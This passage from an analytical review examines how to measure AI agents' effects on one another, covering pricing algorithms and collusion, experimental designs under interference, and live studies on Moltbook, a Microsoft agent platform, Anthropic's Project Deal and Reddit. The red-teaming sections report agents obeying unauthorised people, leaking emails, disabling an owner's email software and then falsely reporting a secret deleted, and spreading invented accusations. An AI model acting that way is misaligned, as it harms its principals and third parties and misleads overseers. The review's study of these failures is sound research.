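Inferred adoption may not be real adoption, because the speed of response to competitors is a marker of the software but also part of how stations compete. A local price war that made both stations react faster could look like joint adoption, and whatever caused the price war could affect margins as well. The brand instrument reduces this risk, since a local event doesn't normally change how many of a brand's stations adopt across the country. But a brand might introduce a new pricing strategy along with the software, and the estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of the strategy. As a check, the 2021 draft used the availability and quality of local broadband as the instrument instead, because the software needs a fast connection. The results were similar, though somewhat larger.

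*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) observes which algorithm each Swedish station used from 2021 to 2023. The few stations that adopted AI changed their prices much more often, but their average margins were somewhat lower, even though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This seems to contradict the German result, but with so few AI stations, most probably competed with stations that used simpler rules or manual pricing. The closest German comparison is a market with one adopter, where margins did not rise.

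Whether the German software had learned to collude is more disputed. Hammond and colleagues, citing the 2020 figures, wrote that the results "strongly suggest" it had. In the 2021 draft, margins started to rise about a year after both stations had adopted the software. By then, stations had become more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with their own, but no more likely to respond immediately to an increase. This looks like punishment for undercutting, which can sustain high prices because a station that cuts its price gains little before its rival follows.

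Pricing programs have learned to collude in laboratory experiments, but the time they took is a problem for this explanation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) compares a more advanced learning program with an early type that needed about a million pricing periods. German stations changed prices about once an hour on average, so a million periods would take over a century. The more advanced program needed about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years, and reached stable high prices in 36% of tests. Six years is still longer than the German stations took, but commercial software has a head start because it trains on historical prices before it goes into use.

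Programs may also raise prices without learning to collude. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can lead to higher prices even when every firm competes. If a station knows that its rival will match any cut immediately, it has little reason to cut, and no program has to learn this over thousands of trials. This could explain the quick responses in Germany, but it explains the year's delay less easily. The 2021 draft mentions another possibility, that algorithms make correlated mistakes. For example, if two programs happen to test a high price on the same day, both stations lose few customers, and each program may overestimate its customers' willingness to pay high prices.

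All of these explanations involve one station's pricing affecting the other's results, so the evidence for interaction is stronger than the evidence for collusion. But it can't show whether the programs were separate, because the researchers did not know which software each station had bought. If two competitors used the same supplier, its program might have combined their data or set both prices to raise their joint profit, and the "interaction" would have taken place inside one system.

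*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines this possibility more directly by studying batteries in electricity markets whose owners use outside companies to prepare their bids. It estimates what each battery gives up by selling power now instead of later, then makes small changes to the bids and recalculates the market's result. The batteries held back more power than their owners' separate interests seemed to justify. This is consistent with software that accounts for other clients' profits, but a cost missing from the model could produce the same pattern. The paper still describes direct evidence on algorithms and collusion as scarce. For petrol, Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software, which would show whether competing stations had bought the same program.

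## Random assignment when agents affect one another

The petrol researchers needed an instrumental variable because stations chose whether to adopt the software. Assigning it by lottery would have made adopters and other stations alike on average. A lottery does the same for AI agents, but the usual analysis of a randomised trial also assumes that treating one agent does not affect the others.

Statisticians define two potential outcomes for each agent i in a trial, Yᵢ(1) if it is treated and Yᵢ(0) if it is not. The effect of the treatment on that agent is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for each agent, but if they assign the treatment at random, the difference between the treated and untreated averages estimates the average effect.

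Giving each agent only two potential outcomes assumes that its outcome depends only on its own treatment. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), the assumption is reasonable in farm trials if there is enough space between the plots, but it fails in vaccine trials because vaccinated people also protect their neighbours. It also fails when agents interact. In Vaid's networks, one planted cheat changed how agents with ordinary instructions later behaved. This effect, called interference, makes each agent's outcome depend on the assignments of all the agents. With twenty agents, each treated or not, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations of assignments, so each agent has over a million potential outcomes, and a trial reveals only one of them.

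Interference biases the result when a company tests a new button, but researchers studying how agents affect one another often want to measure it, just as a vaccine trial can measure herd immunity.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

Epidemiologists encountered this problem first. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, traces it to Ronald Ross, who in 1916 distinguished between events whose frequency depends on how many people they have already affected and events whose frequency does not. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) worked out which effects a trial can estimate when it treats some members of some groups and no one in other groups.

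Suppose a platform tries out a new instruction file. In untouched communities, 2% of agents' actions are harmful. In other communities, a randomly chosen half of the agents receive the file. There, 12% of the treated agents' actions are harmful, and 8% of the untreated agents' actions. The effects are

direct effect = treated − untreated in the same communities = 12 − 8 = 4 points

spillover effect = untreated in treated communities − untouched communities = 8 − 2 = 6 points

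total effect = treated − untouched communities = 12 − 2 = 10 points

A researcher who ran the lottery only inside communities would report 4 points and miss more than half of the harm to a treated agent's behaviour. Halloran also defines an overall effect, the difference between community averages, which here is 10 − 2 = 8 points. None of these figures is the effect of giving the file to every agent, because each agent would then have more treated neighbours and the spillover could be larger.

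Spillovers can also go in the opposite direction. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes social spillovers, in which behaviour influences connected peers, from competitive ones, in which a treatment affects rivals. Suppose treated sales agents make 12 sales a day and their untreated rivals make 8, while agents in untouched markets make 10. Comparing treated and untreated agents within the same market shows a gain of 4, although the treatment has only moved sales from untreated agents to treated ones.

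### Exposure mappings

Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, offer a general way to reduce a million potential outcomes to a few. Their exposure mapping is a function f(z, θᵢ), where z is the full list of assignments and θᵢ is a set of facts about agent i, such as its contacts. The function returns the agent's class of exposure. A simple mapping has four classes, based on whether the agent is treated and whether it has a treated contact. If the mapping is right, any two assignments that put an agent in the same class give it the same outcome.

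Aronow and Samii applied a version of this to a programme against conflict in American schools. A lottery picked 28 of 56 schools to host the programme, and a second lottery picked half of the eligible students there to take part. The study measured whether students wore the programme's wristband. Compared with students in the other schools, participants were about 30 percentage points more likely to wear one, and non-participants with a participating friend were about 15 points more likely. For non-participants without such a friend, the estimate was 6 points, but the margin of error included zero, so it is unclear how much of the 15 points came through friends and how much through the school as a whole.

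Well-connected agents are more likely to be exposed. If a tenth of all agents are treated, an agent with two contacts has a 19% chance of having at least one treated contact, and an agent with 20 contacts has an 88% chance. Simply comparing exposed with unexposed agents is therefore misleading, because it largely compares agents with many contacts to agents with few. Aronow and Samii correct for this by weighting each outcome by one over the probability of the exposure, which researchers can calculate because they assigned the treatment at random. In a simulation on real friendship networks, the unweighted comparison overstated a spillover effect of about 0.5 by 0.42, while the weighted one had no noticeable bias.

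The mapping is an assumption about who affects whom. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) stresses that the main proofs in this literature depend on the mapping being correct. If it is wrong, according to Aronow and Samii, the estimate averages over the influences the mapping left out, weighted by how often that experiment's random assignment produces them. The estimate is still a causal effect, but it may not carry over to a trial that treats a different share of agents. For platforms like Moltbook, the list of contacts is the weakest part of the mapping, because public records show who replied to a post but not who read it, and an agent can copy a method from a post without replying.

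### Assigning whole communities

The simplest design avoids mapping contacts altogether:

1. Divide the agents into communities that have little contact with one another.
2. Choose half of the communities at random and treat every agent in them.
3. Compare the average outcomes of treated and untreated communities.

Randomly assigning whole communities to treatment or control estimates the effect of treating everyone compared with treating no one, which a platform needs to know before it introduces a rule. This design can't separate the direct effect from the spillover, because the treated communities contain no untreated agents.

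Researchers can reduce contact between communities by merging those that share many agents, but this leaves fewer communities to assign. With three treated and three untreated communities, there are only 20 possible assignments, so even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 0.10. With four of each, there are 70 possible assignments, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

A platform may be unwilling to leave half of its communities without a security fix. The Ebola vaccine trial that Halloran describes met a similar objection by varying when people were vaccinated. For each confirmed case, the researchers listed the patient's contacts and their contacts. They randomly assigned each of these groups, called rings, to vaccination either immediately or 21 days later. From the tenth day after assignment, there were no cases among people vaccinated in the immediate rings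 and 16 in the delayed ones. A platform could form similar rings around an agent that has begun to spread malicious instructions. The trial would then take place where harm is spreading, although its result might not apply to agents far from an outbreak.

### Varying the treated share

Hudgens and Halloran studied a design with two lotteries, like the one in the school programme:

1. Give each community a treated share at random, for example 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%.
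2. Within each community, choose that share of agents at random and treat them.
3. Compare treated with untreated agents inside each community, and both with agents in untouched communities.

This design gives the direct, spillover and total effects, and shows how they change with the share treated. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial of a health programme in Honduras, used it with villages and households. The analysis assumed that households affected one another only within a village, and that a household's outcome depended only on its own treatment and the proportion of households treated, not on which ones were treated. The second assumption is doubtful for agents. Four accounts wrote almost a third of Moltbook's early comments, and treating one of them is not equivalent to treating an agent that never posts.

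The design also needs groups that don't overlap. *Methods for Assessing Spillover in Network-Based Studies of HIV/AIDS Prevention* points out that if each person's group consists of their own contacts, groups share members and the two-stage design may not be feasible. Even with separate communities, each treatment share needs several communities, so testing more shares quickly leaves few communities for each.

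### The route-choice experiment

The team that had studied agents choosing between two servers ran an experiment that shows why the share matters. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had players choose repeatedly between two identical roads. When n of N players take a road, the trip lasts

20 + 80 × n ÷ N minutes

If players split evenly between the two roads, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. Before each choice, players received a broadcast. One version gave the previous day's travel times on both roads. Another named the road that had been less crowded and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it.

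In groups of 20 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, the researchers sent the warning to some agents and the travel times to the rest. The typical trip took 71 minutes when no agent received the warning, 65 when five did, 69 with ten, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. Comparing only none with all would suggest that the warning adds 24 minutes to the typical trip, but warning a quarter of the agents shortened it by six. A few warned agents evened out the traffic because nearly all of them avoided the emptier road, while most agents with travel times chose it. The researchers did only three runs at each share, but they found a similar pattern in groups of 50.

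In September 2026 the researchers put people and agents on the same roads. Each room had 20 players, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were agents, and everyone received the warning for 40 rounds. The study used eight rooms for each number of agents, with 240 people in total. It was a laboratory study, because the researchers built the game. Imbalance in the table is the average distance between a road's share of players and one half, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

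| Agents among 20 players | Imbalance | People's choices that went to the emptier road | People's travel time (minutes) | Agents' travel time (minutes) | Average for the room (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (earlier rooms) | 0.09 | 51% | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 65% | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 83% | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 91% | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

In the rooms with 15 agents, the agents' trips took 36.7 minutes longer than the people's. Half of that gap is a spillover, because the agents left the people an almost empty road. Compared with trips in all-human rooms, the people's trips were 18.3 minutes shorter and the agents' were 18.4 minutes longer. Comparing agents with people in the same room therefore doubles the agents' apparent loss, whereas in the instruction-file example this kind of comparison understated the harm. The all-human rooms are an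 imperfect baseline because they ran about a week earlier and were not part of the same assignment.

Ezaki and colleagues also warn that they filled the rooms that needed more people first, so early arrivals tended to end up with 5 agents and late arrivals with 15. If early arrivals were more attentive, for instance, the two kinds of room would have differed for reasons unrelated to the agents. The researchers also completed six of the 24 rooms after seeing earlier results, two with 5 agents and four with 15.

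Arrival order can't explain much of the imbalance in the 15-agent rooms, because nearly all the agents there took the same road. Even if every person had taken the other road, imbalance would have averaged 0.238, close to the observed 0.259. Arrival order is a bigger concern for the people's behaviour, which might have differed between rooms anyway. But there is evidence that people also adapted within rooms. With 15 agents, the share of people choosing the emptier road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten.

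### Switching between rules

Some platforms have no separate communities to assign. Researchers can then switch the whole platform back and forth:

1. Divide the trial into periods, such as days.
2. Draw lots to decide whether the old or the new rule applies in each period.
3. Compare the average outcomes under the two rules, leaving out the start of each period.

Moltbook did not randomize or repeat its own rule changes, so other events could easily distort the comparisons. Usually only a platform's owner can switch a rule for everyone, but on the open platforms that Condom-Tibau and colleagues recommend, an outside researcher could at least switch a feed on and off for the agents whose owners had subscribed to it. Either approach measures the effect on the whole group, with direct and spillover effects combined.

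The main threat is carryover, in which a treatment's effects outlast its period. Suppose a new rule raises the rate of harmful actions from 2% to 12%, and half of the increase lasts through the next period. If the old and new rules strictly alternate, the rate under the old rule is 7%, and the estimated effect is 5 percentage points instead of 10.

Ezaki and colleagues observed carryover when they replaced the warning with travel times halfway through some all-agent runs. In the next round, nearly every agent moved to the emptier road and made it the crowded one, so trips still took 94 to 100 minutes. From five rounds after the switch, trips took 67 to 74 minutes, about the same as in groups that had received travel times all along. Leaving out five rounds would have been enough here, but these agents remembered only their own last five trips.

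If an agent that keeps notes saves a way of cheating while one rule applies, the method is still in its files after the rule has ended. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) notes that some methods assume a fixed limit on how long this carryover lasts, and permanent memory may have no such limit. In a laboratory, researchers can wipe the agents' memories between periods, but owners of working agents are unlikely to agree to that. If the platform has communities, researchers can introduce the rule in each one at a random date and never withdraw it. They would then learn the effect of introducing the rule but not of removing it.

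### Randomising both sides of a market

When a buyer's agent gets a new feature, the sellers it deals with are affected too. *Causal inference in two-sided randomization designs* (2026) therefore treats each pair of a buyer and a seller as the unit of analysis. A simple version works as follows:

1. Choose half of the buyers' agents at random.
2. Separately, choose half of the sellers' agents at random.
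3. Turn on the feature, such as a faster way to negotiate, only between a chosen buyer and a chosen seller.
4. Compare the four kinds of pair.

Say 20 in 100 pairs make a deal when neither agent was chosen, 17 when only the buyer was, 19 when only the seller was, and 28 when both were. A pair with only a chosen buyer can't use the feature, so its 3 missing deals suggest that the buyer has taken business to sellers with whom the feature works. The seller's side loses 1 deal in the same way. Treated pairs make 8 more deals than pairs in which neither agent was chosen. If the two losses simply add up, the feature's direct effect is larger:

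28 − 17 − 19 + 20 = 12 deals per 100 pairs

The reduction to four outcomes requires interference to be local, roughly meaning that a pair's result depends only on what happens to its own buyer and seller. If the feature changes prices across the whole market, it also affects pairs in which neither agent was chosen, and the design can't detect this because it has no untouched market for comparison. Agents that both buy and sell also complicate the design because they belong to both lotteries. Although 1,000 buyers and 1,000 sellers form a million pairs, pairs that share an agent are not independent observations.

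### Agents that move

Community designs assume that the communities stay separate, but an agent can easily visit many of them. In the instruction-file example, if visitors from treated communities raise the rate of harmful actions in untreated communities from 2% to 4%, the estimated total effect drops from 10 percentage points to 8. The estimated spillover, which is the effect that studies of interaction are meant to measure, drops from 6 points to 4, while the direct effect stays at 4.

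Researchers can reduce this problem by recording each agent's home community before random assignment and counting the agent there wherever it goes later. They can also log visits, or leave out communities with many visitors from both groups. Some contact happens outside the platform. For example, an owner with agents in two communities may notice that one agent is doing well and copy its instructions to the other. Assigning owners instead of agents would prevent this, but researchers would need to know which agents belong to the same owner.

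Researchers may not know which accounts are agents. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, give each account a probability of being human and assign the treatment at random. They group the accounts so that the groups differ in their expected share of humans and in how much treatment they received. They estimate what would happen to people if every account were treated, and if none were, from how the groups' average outcomes change over time. The method doesn't require knowing which accounts interact with each other. The fitted model also has separate terms for AI agents, so in principle the same calculation could be done for them.

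Overman and colleagues tested their method in a simulation in which language models played both the people and the agents. On a real platform, the result would depend on how accurate the probabilities are, and attempts to identify human-run accounts on Moltbook suggest that accurate ones are hard to get.

### Effective sample size

Agents that influence one another tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional agent in a community adds less information than an independent one would. The standard correction, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Kish (1965), is the design effect:

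design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of agents in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. For 1,000 agents in ten groups of 100, with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is

1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 1,000 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 92

The true margin of error is about 3.3 times (√10.9) as wide as it would be for independent agents. Making the groups larger barely helps, because ten groups with this correlation provide no more information than 100 independent agents, whatever their size. Splitting the same 1,000 agents into 100 groups of ten raises the effective sample size to 526. The correction matters most when researchers assign whole communities. It matters less when they compare agents within one community, because shared influences cancel out.

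For groups of unequal size, the average size is usually a reasonable substitute for m. It would be a poor one on Moltbook, where a single community received most of the posts.

There is little evidence on how large ρ is among AI agents. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had groups of eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds. Their estimates of ρ ranged from −0.079 to 0.129. At 0.129, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. At the same correlation in groups of 100, 1,000 agents would provide about as much as 73 independent ones, but the correlation may change with group size. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a model in which correlation can fall as a team grows.

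Zheng and colleagues' main result is that the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire changed more after the discussions than those of copies given the same instructions but no discussion. The difference was about 0.18 points per trait. This is a change in the average answer, not a correlation between agents, and copies that wrote a similar amount alone showed about three quarters of it. Their advice to count each interacting group as one observation is still sound, because the group's members share a history whatever the correlation turns out to be.

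Ezaki and colleagues followed the same principle and compared rooms instead of players. They arranged the 24 rooms in eight blocks, each with one room of every kind. In all eight blocks, the room with 15 agents was more unbalanced than the room with 5. If the blocks were independent and chance alone decided the direction in each, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256. But the researchers had planned to recruit people for two blocks at a time. Treating each pair as one unit raises the probability to 1 in 16, and joining all blocks that shared any recruitment period raises it to 1 in 4. With so few units, neither of these two checks could have given a probability below the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect.

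The formula also assumes that the groups are independent of one another, which copies of a single model may not be, even if they never meet. For an estimate of the average failure rate across n agents, a correlation of ρ₂ between agents in different groups adds a term:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ + (n − m)ρ₂

In the example, a ρ₂ of only 0.02 increases the design effect from 10.9 to 28.9, so the 1,000 agents provide about as much information as 35 independent agents would.

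Randomisation partly protects a comparison from habits that treated and untreated groups share, because those habits cancel out, but the result may still apply to only one model. In the main all-agent experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, which used groups of 50 and kept the model's reasoning mode off, the warning led all ten GPT-5.4 mini groups to crowd onto one road and stay there. With reasoning on, none of ten warned groups did the same, and neither did any of the five running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or the five on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The ten matching runs are strong evidence about GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, but they count as only one observation about AI agents in general. A supplier may also update a shared model during a trial. If this happens on the day a platform switches rules, every group changes at once, and the update will look like an effect of the rule unless the researchers have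 recorded the model's version.

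## Experiments that place agents in live settings

Most of these designs need a platform's cooperation, or at least enough separate groups to compare. Researchers who have neither can still put their own agents into a live setting, or try to provoke failures among agents already running there. Four studies published between February and May 2026 did this, in settings ranging from an open social network to a market inside one company.

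### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

The most open setting was Moltbook, where Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*). One agent was a control with default settings, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four had different personality files, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules. The rules gave an agent either high autonomy (post freely) or low autonomy (check each action for accuracy and safety first), and either a lasting memory or none.

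| Agent | Difference from the control | Words per post or comment | Contradictions per sentence | Communities visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 92 | 10.8% | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: brief and certain | 9 | 3.2% | 5 |
| Explainer | Personality: thorough and cooperative | 261 | 10.6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | Personality: argumentative | 122 | 32.7% | 7 |
| Mirror | Personality: agreeable | 84 | 7.7% | 4 |
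| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 16.3% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 20.2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 15.4% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 13.6% | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: high autonomy, memory | 89 | 6.3% | 8 |
| Sentinel | Rules: low autonomy, memory | 85 | 4.8% | 4 |
| Drifter | Rules: high autonomy, no memory | 66 | 5.8% | 5 |
| Ghost | Rules: low autonomy, no memory | 93 | 7.0% | 11 |

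Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file has the strongest effect on how agents write, mainly because post and comment length differed 28-fold between Oracle and Explainer. But Oracle was instructed to speak rarely and with certainty, so its short comments mostly show that it followed its instructions. The result still shows that agents kept to their files for a week on a platform full of other agents' posts.

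The study ran only one agent in each condition. Each agent wrote many posts and comments, but these all came from a single history, so each row of the table is one observation. Two agents with identical settings would also have differed somewhat, and the study had no identical pair to show by how much. This hardly affects the gap between 9 and 261 words, but it makes the smaller differences much harder to interpret. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost visited eleven communities because an agent without memory can't get into the habit of returning to the same ones. But Drifter also had no memory, and it visited only five, fewer than Maverick, which did have memory. The effect of memory may depend on the other setting, or the four agents may just have differed by chance.

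Another problem with the comparisons to the control is that each session began with a short instruction whose wording differed between groups. The control and the personality agents were told to follow their personality file, the rules agents to follow their operating rules, and the model agents only to "engage with the platform". An agent in the model or rules group therefore differed from the control in both its instruction and the feature being tested. All four model agents had a higher contradiction score than the control and all four rules agents had a lower one, which the different instructions could have caused. Comparisons within a group avoid this problem. The score is also crude, because it counts words such as "but" and "however", which are common in sentences that contradict nobody.

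The study measured only what its own agents wrote and where they wrote it, and it ran no copies of them without contact with other agents, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of interaction. Researchers could have estimated such an effect in this setting by running several copies of Contrarian and Mirror and comparing the replies that each kind received from agents outside the study.

### Testers against agents

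In a live laboratory study, Shapira and colleagues ran six agents on isolated virtual machines but let them send email and post on Moltbook. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail, and the paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and one gave such a person a list of 124 emails. The same agent disabled its owner's email software to protect a stranger's secret, then reported that it had deleted the secret, which was still in the mailbox.

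The researchers also describe five cases in which their attempts largely failed. In one, an agent that had refused a suspicious request warned a second agent that had complied, and the two agreed on a stricter policy without being asked.

In seven of the eleven cases, the failure did not depend on a second agent. The clearest case of interaction is a conversation between two agents that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A researcher had told each agent to answer whatever the other posted, so the case shows that agents can keep following an open-ended instruction for days, not that they fall into loops on their own. When a researcher only asked the same two agents to compare notes on their projects, the exchange ended by itself after about six minutes.

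Microsoft Research tested a larger but more closed population of over 100 agents on the company's internal platform. A timer activated each agent every few minutes, and the agents had a forum, private messages, a currency and a marketplace. In one test, a harmful message reached all six agents in a group, and each of them disclosed private data. The message circulated for over twelve minutes and caused more than 100 model calls at the expense of the agents' principals. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

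In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against a second agent and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented further evidence. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments, and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Microsoft does not report how many comments an ordinary post or a true accusation attracted, so it is hard to tell how much of the response was due to the accusation and how much to agents that wake every few minutes and comment on whatever is popular.

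A few agents also developed protective habits. One began regularly posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later used its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft concludes that these habits spread from a few agents to others. The shared wording supports this, but agents running on the same model can produce the same phrases independently, as Anthropic's story-writing agents did. Showing the manifesto to a random half of the agents would have tested this better.

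The spread of such habits also complicates the tests. Microsoft's attacks started the discussion that led to the manifesto, so the agents in later tests were no longer the population the researchers had begun with. An attack that failed late in the series might have succeeded at the start.

### What a successful attack proves

Like other red-teaming exercises, the two studies can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. They did not record every failed attempt, and in at least one case several researchers failed before someone succeeded. If an attack works 1% of the time, a team that makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and its case report will read much like the report of an attack that works every time.

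Even a complete count of attempts would only show how often these testers succeeded against these agents. How often the failure happens in ordinary use also depends on how often anyone tries to cause it, which a red team can't measure. Microsoft's account has the same limits. It reports that "many" agents complied in one test and "a subset" resisted, and it recommends controlled benchmarks to measure the risks.

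Such cases are still valuable to people who secure platforms, who need to know which failures are possible before they become common. They are less useful for choosing between defences, which requires comparable groups with and without each defence.

### A market for employees

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had the most closed of the four settings and the strongest design. Agents running on Claude bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees during one week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to sell and buy, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated on Slack, a workplace chat program, without consulting its owner.

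Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. In two markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person's agent was equally likely to use Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents listed over 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods.

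In the mixed markets, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals on average than people whose agent was Haiku (p = 0.001). For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices, on sale prices.

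Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, these differences are better evidence of cause than the comparisons between single agents on Moltbook. They don't show what would happen if everyone had the better model, because an Opus agent may gain a deal by taking it from a Haiku agent, as with the sales agents in the previous section. The published totals are weak evidence of this. The four markets produced 782 deals, so the three simulated ones averaged about 199, more than the 186 in the real all-Opus market. But one of the three was also all-Opus, and Anthropic's account doesn't give its count separately. The p-values may also be too low, because the calculation assumes that people are independent although all the agents in a market could trade with one another, and there were only two mixed markets.

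Anthropic also reports that items sold for $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. Much of that $5.55 gap probably reflects differences in the goods, because when Anthropic compared the same items, buyers with Haiku paid only $2.45 more than buyers with Opus.

The employees hardly noticed their disadvantage, rating deals by either model as equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral). Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This sample is too small to distinguish a modest preference from none, so the fairness ratings are the better evidence. All of these data come from volunteers at one AI company trading with colleagues.

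### Who agreed to take part

Volunteers in Project Deal knew that agents would trade for them. Anthropic did not tell them which market was real or which model each person had until they had completed a survey. Withholding this information could not cost anyone money, because participants were randomly disadvantaged only in the simulated markets.

The owners of the other agents on Moltbook had no such choice. Wilson and colleagues instructed their thirteen agents to comment on other agents' posts in every session. If Moltbook's limit of 100 comments a day still applied, the agents could have written up to 9,100 comments in a week, and each comment might have prompted a reply that another owner had to pay for. Arguably, people who put an agent on a public forum expect strangers' agents to comment, and thirteen more make little difference. This is a fair defence of agents that behave like ordinary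 members, but it is weaker for an agent designed to argue and would not justify an attack.

Moltbook also allows each person only one agent. The study has five authors, so either other people registered at least eight of its agents or the study broke the rule. Its impact statement discusses the rule as a general question of platform integrity and does not mention the consent of other owners.

Even agents in a laboratory can affect people whom the testers did not contact. One agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. An outside agent then put the study's agent on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. In a later test, an agent emailed a false accusation to all its contacts, and it failed to post the accusation on Moltbook only because its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. On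 Microsoft's closed platform, agents forwarded invented security alerts to their human principals.

### Two experiments on Reddit

Two recent experiments on Reddit put automated accounts among people who had not agreed to take part, though neither studied how agents affect one another. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The bots wrote 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and users did not notice. Some accounts adopted false identities, including those of a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments.

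The researchers argued that they had to keep the bots secret because people who knew about them would have reacted differently, making the study unfeasible. They also argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and said they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. The university added that the risks were minimal and the insights important. The first argument has some merit, because people who use bots to manipulate others don't disclose them, and a study with labelled bots would not measure how people respond to undisclosed ones.

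But it only supports hiding the bots from the individual users. The researchers could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. Moderators can refuse, and some questions would then go unanswered. The researchers could also have avoided live users altogether. OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum's posts, although this can't show whether real users change their minds.

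Other critics rejected the claim of minimal risk. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), holds that researchers must tell participants about potential risks, even low ones. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said that members may stop trusting that they are talking to people, a harm that checking each comment could not prevent. The forum depends on that trust. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss research ethics commission, told Swissinfo that the deliberate breach of a community's rules was a bigger problem than the deception. He also doubted the study's scientific quality.

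According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, an ethics committee had reviewed the plan and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and respect the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university said that the results would not be published.

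The second experiment began in April 2025, the month the first became public. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users a symbolic award worth $1 with a one-line message. The account giving the award either looked like a person's or identified itself as a bot. The message either praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or explained that the user had won a lottery. These eight combinations and a group that received nothing made nine randomly assigned conditions, with 2,442 observations in total.

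Most of the results were null. Users were more likely to thank an apparent human than a bot, but no kind of award made them post more in the next twelve hours. Lottery awards from a bot seemed to make them post less (p = 0.027), but this result is tentative because Oda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not make their planned correction for multiple comparisons.

This experiment also lacked informed consent and deceived people. The "human" accounts were automated, and the praise had nothing to do with what the user had written. The deception about the accounts may have been avoidable, since the "humans" gave about 1,100 awards over some nine months, or roughly four a day, which a person could have done by hand. Reddit had stopped supporting automatic awards through its API, and the researchers worked around this with software that operated the website as a person would.

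It was nevertheless far less likely to hurt anyone, because a dollar award with a kind message does less damage than an argument from an account falsely claiming to be an assault victim. As precautions, Oda and colleagues excluded communities devoted to sensitive topics, screened the remaining posts with a word list and a language model, and ran a pilot. They decided against collecting more data because the awards did not seem to benefit anyone, and they planned a public post listing their accounts. The two experiments differ mainly in their risks and precautions, and neither obtained consent from the people it studied.

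### Safeguards
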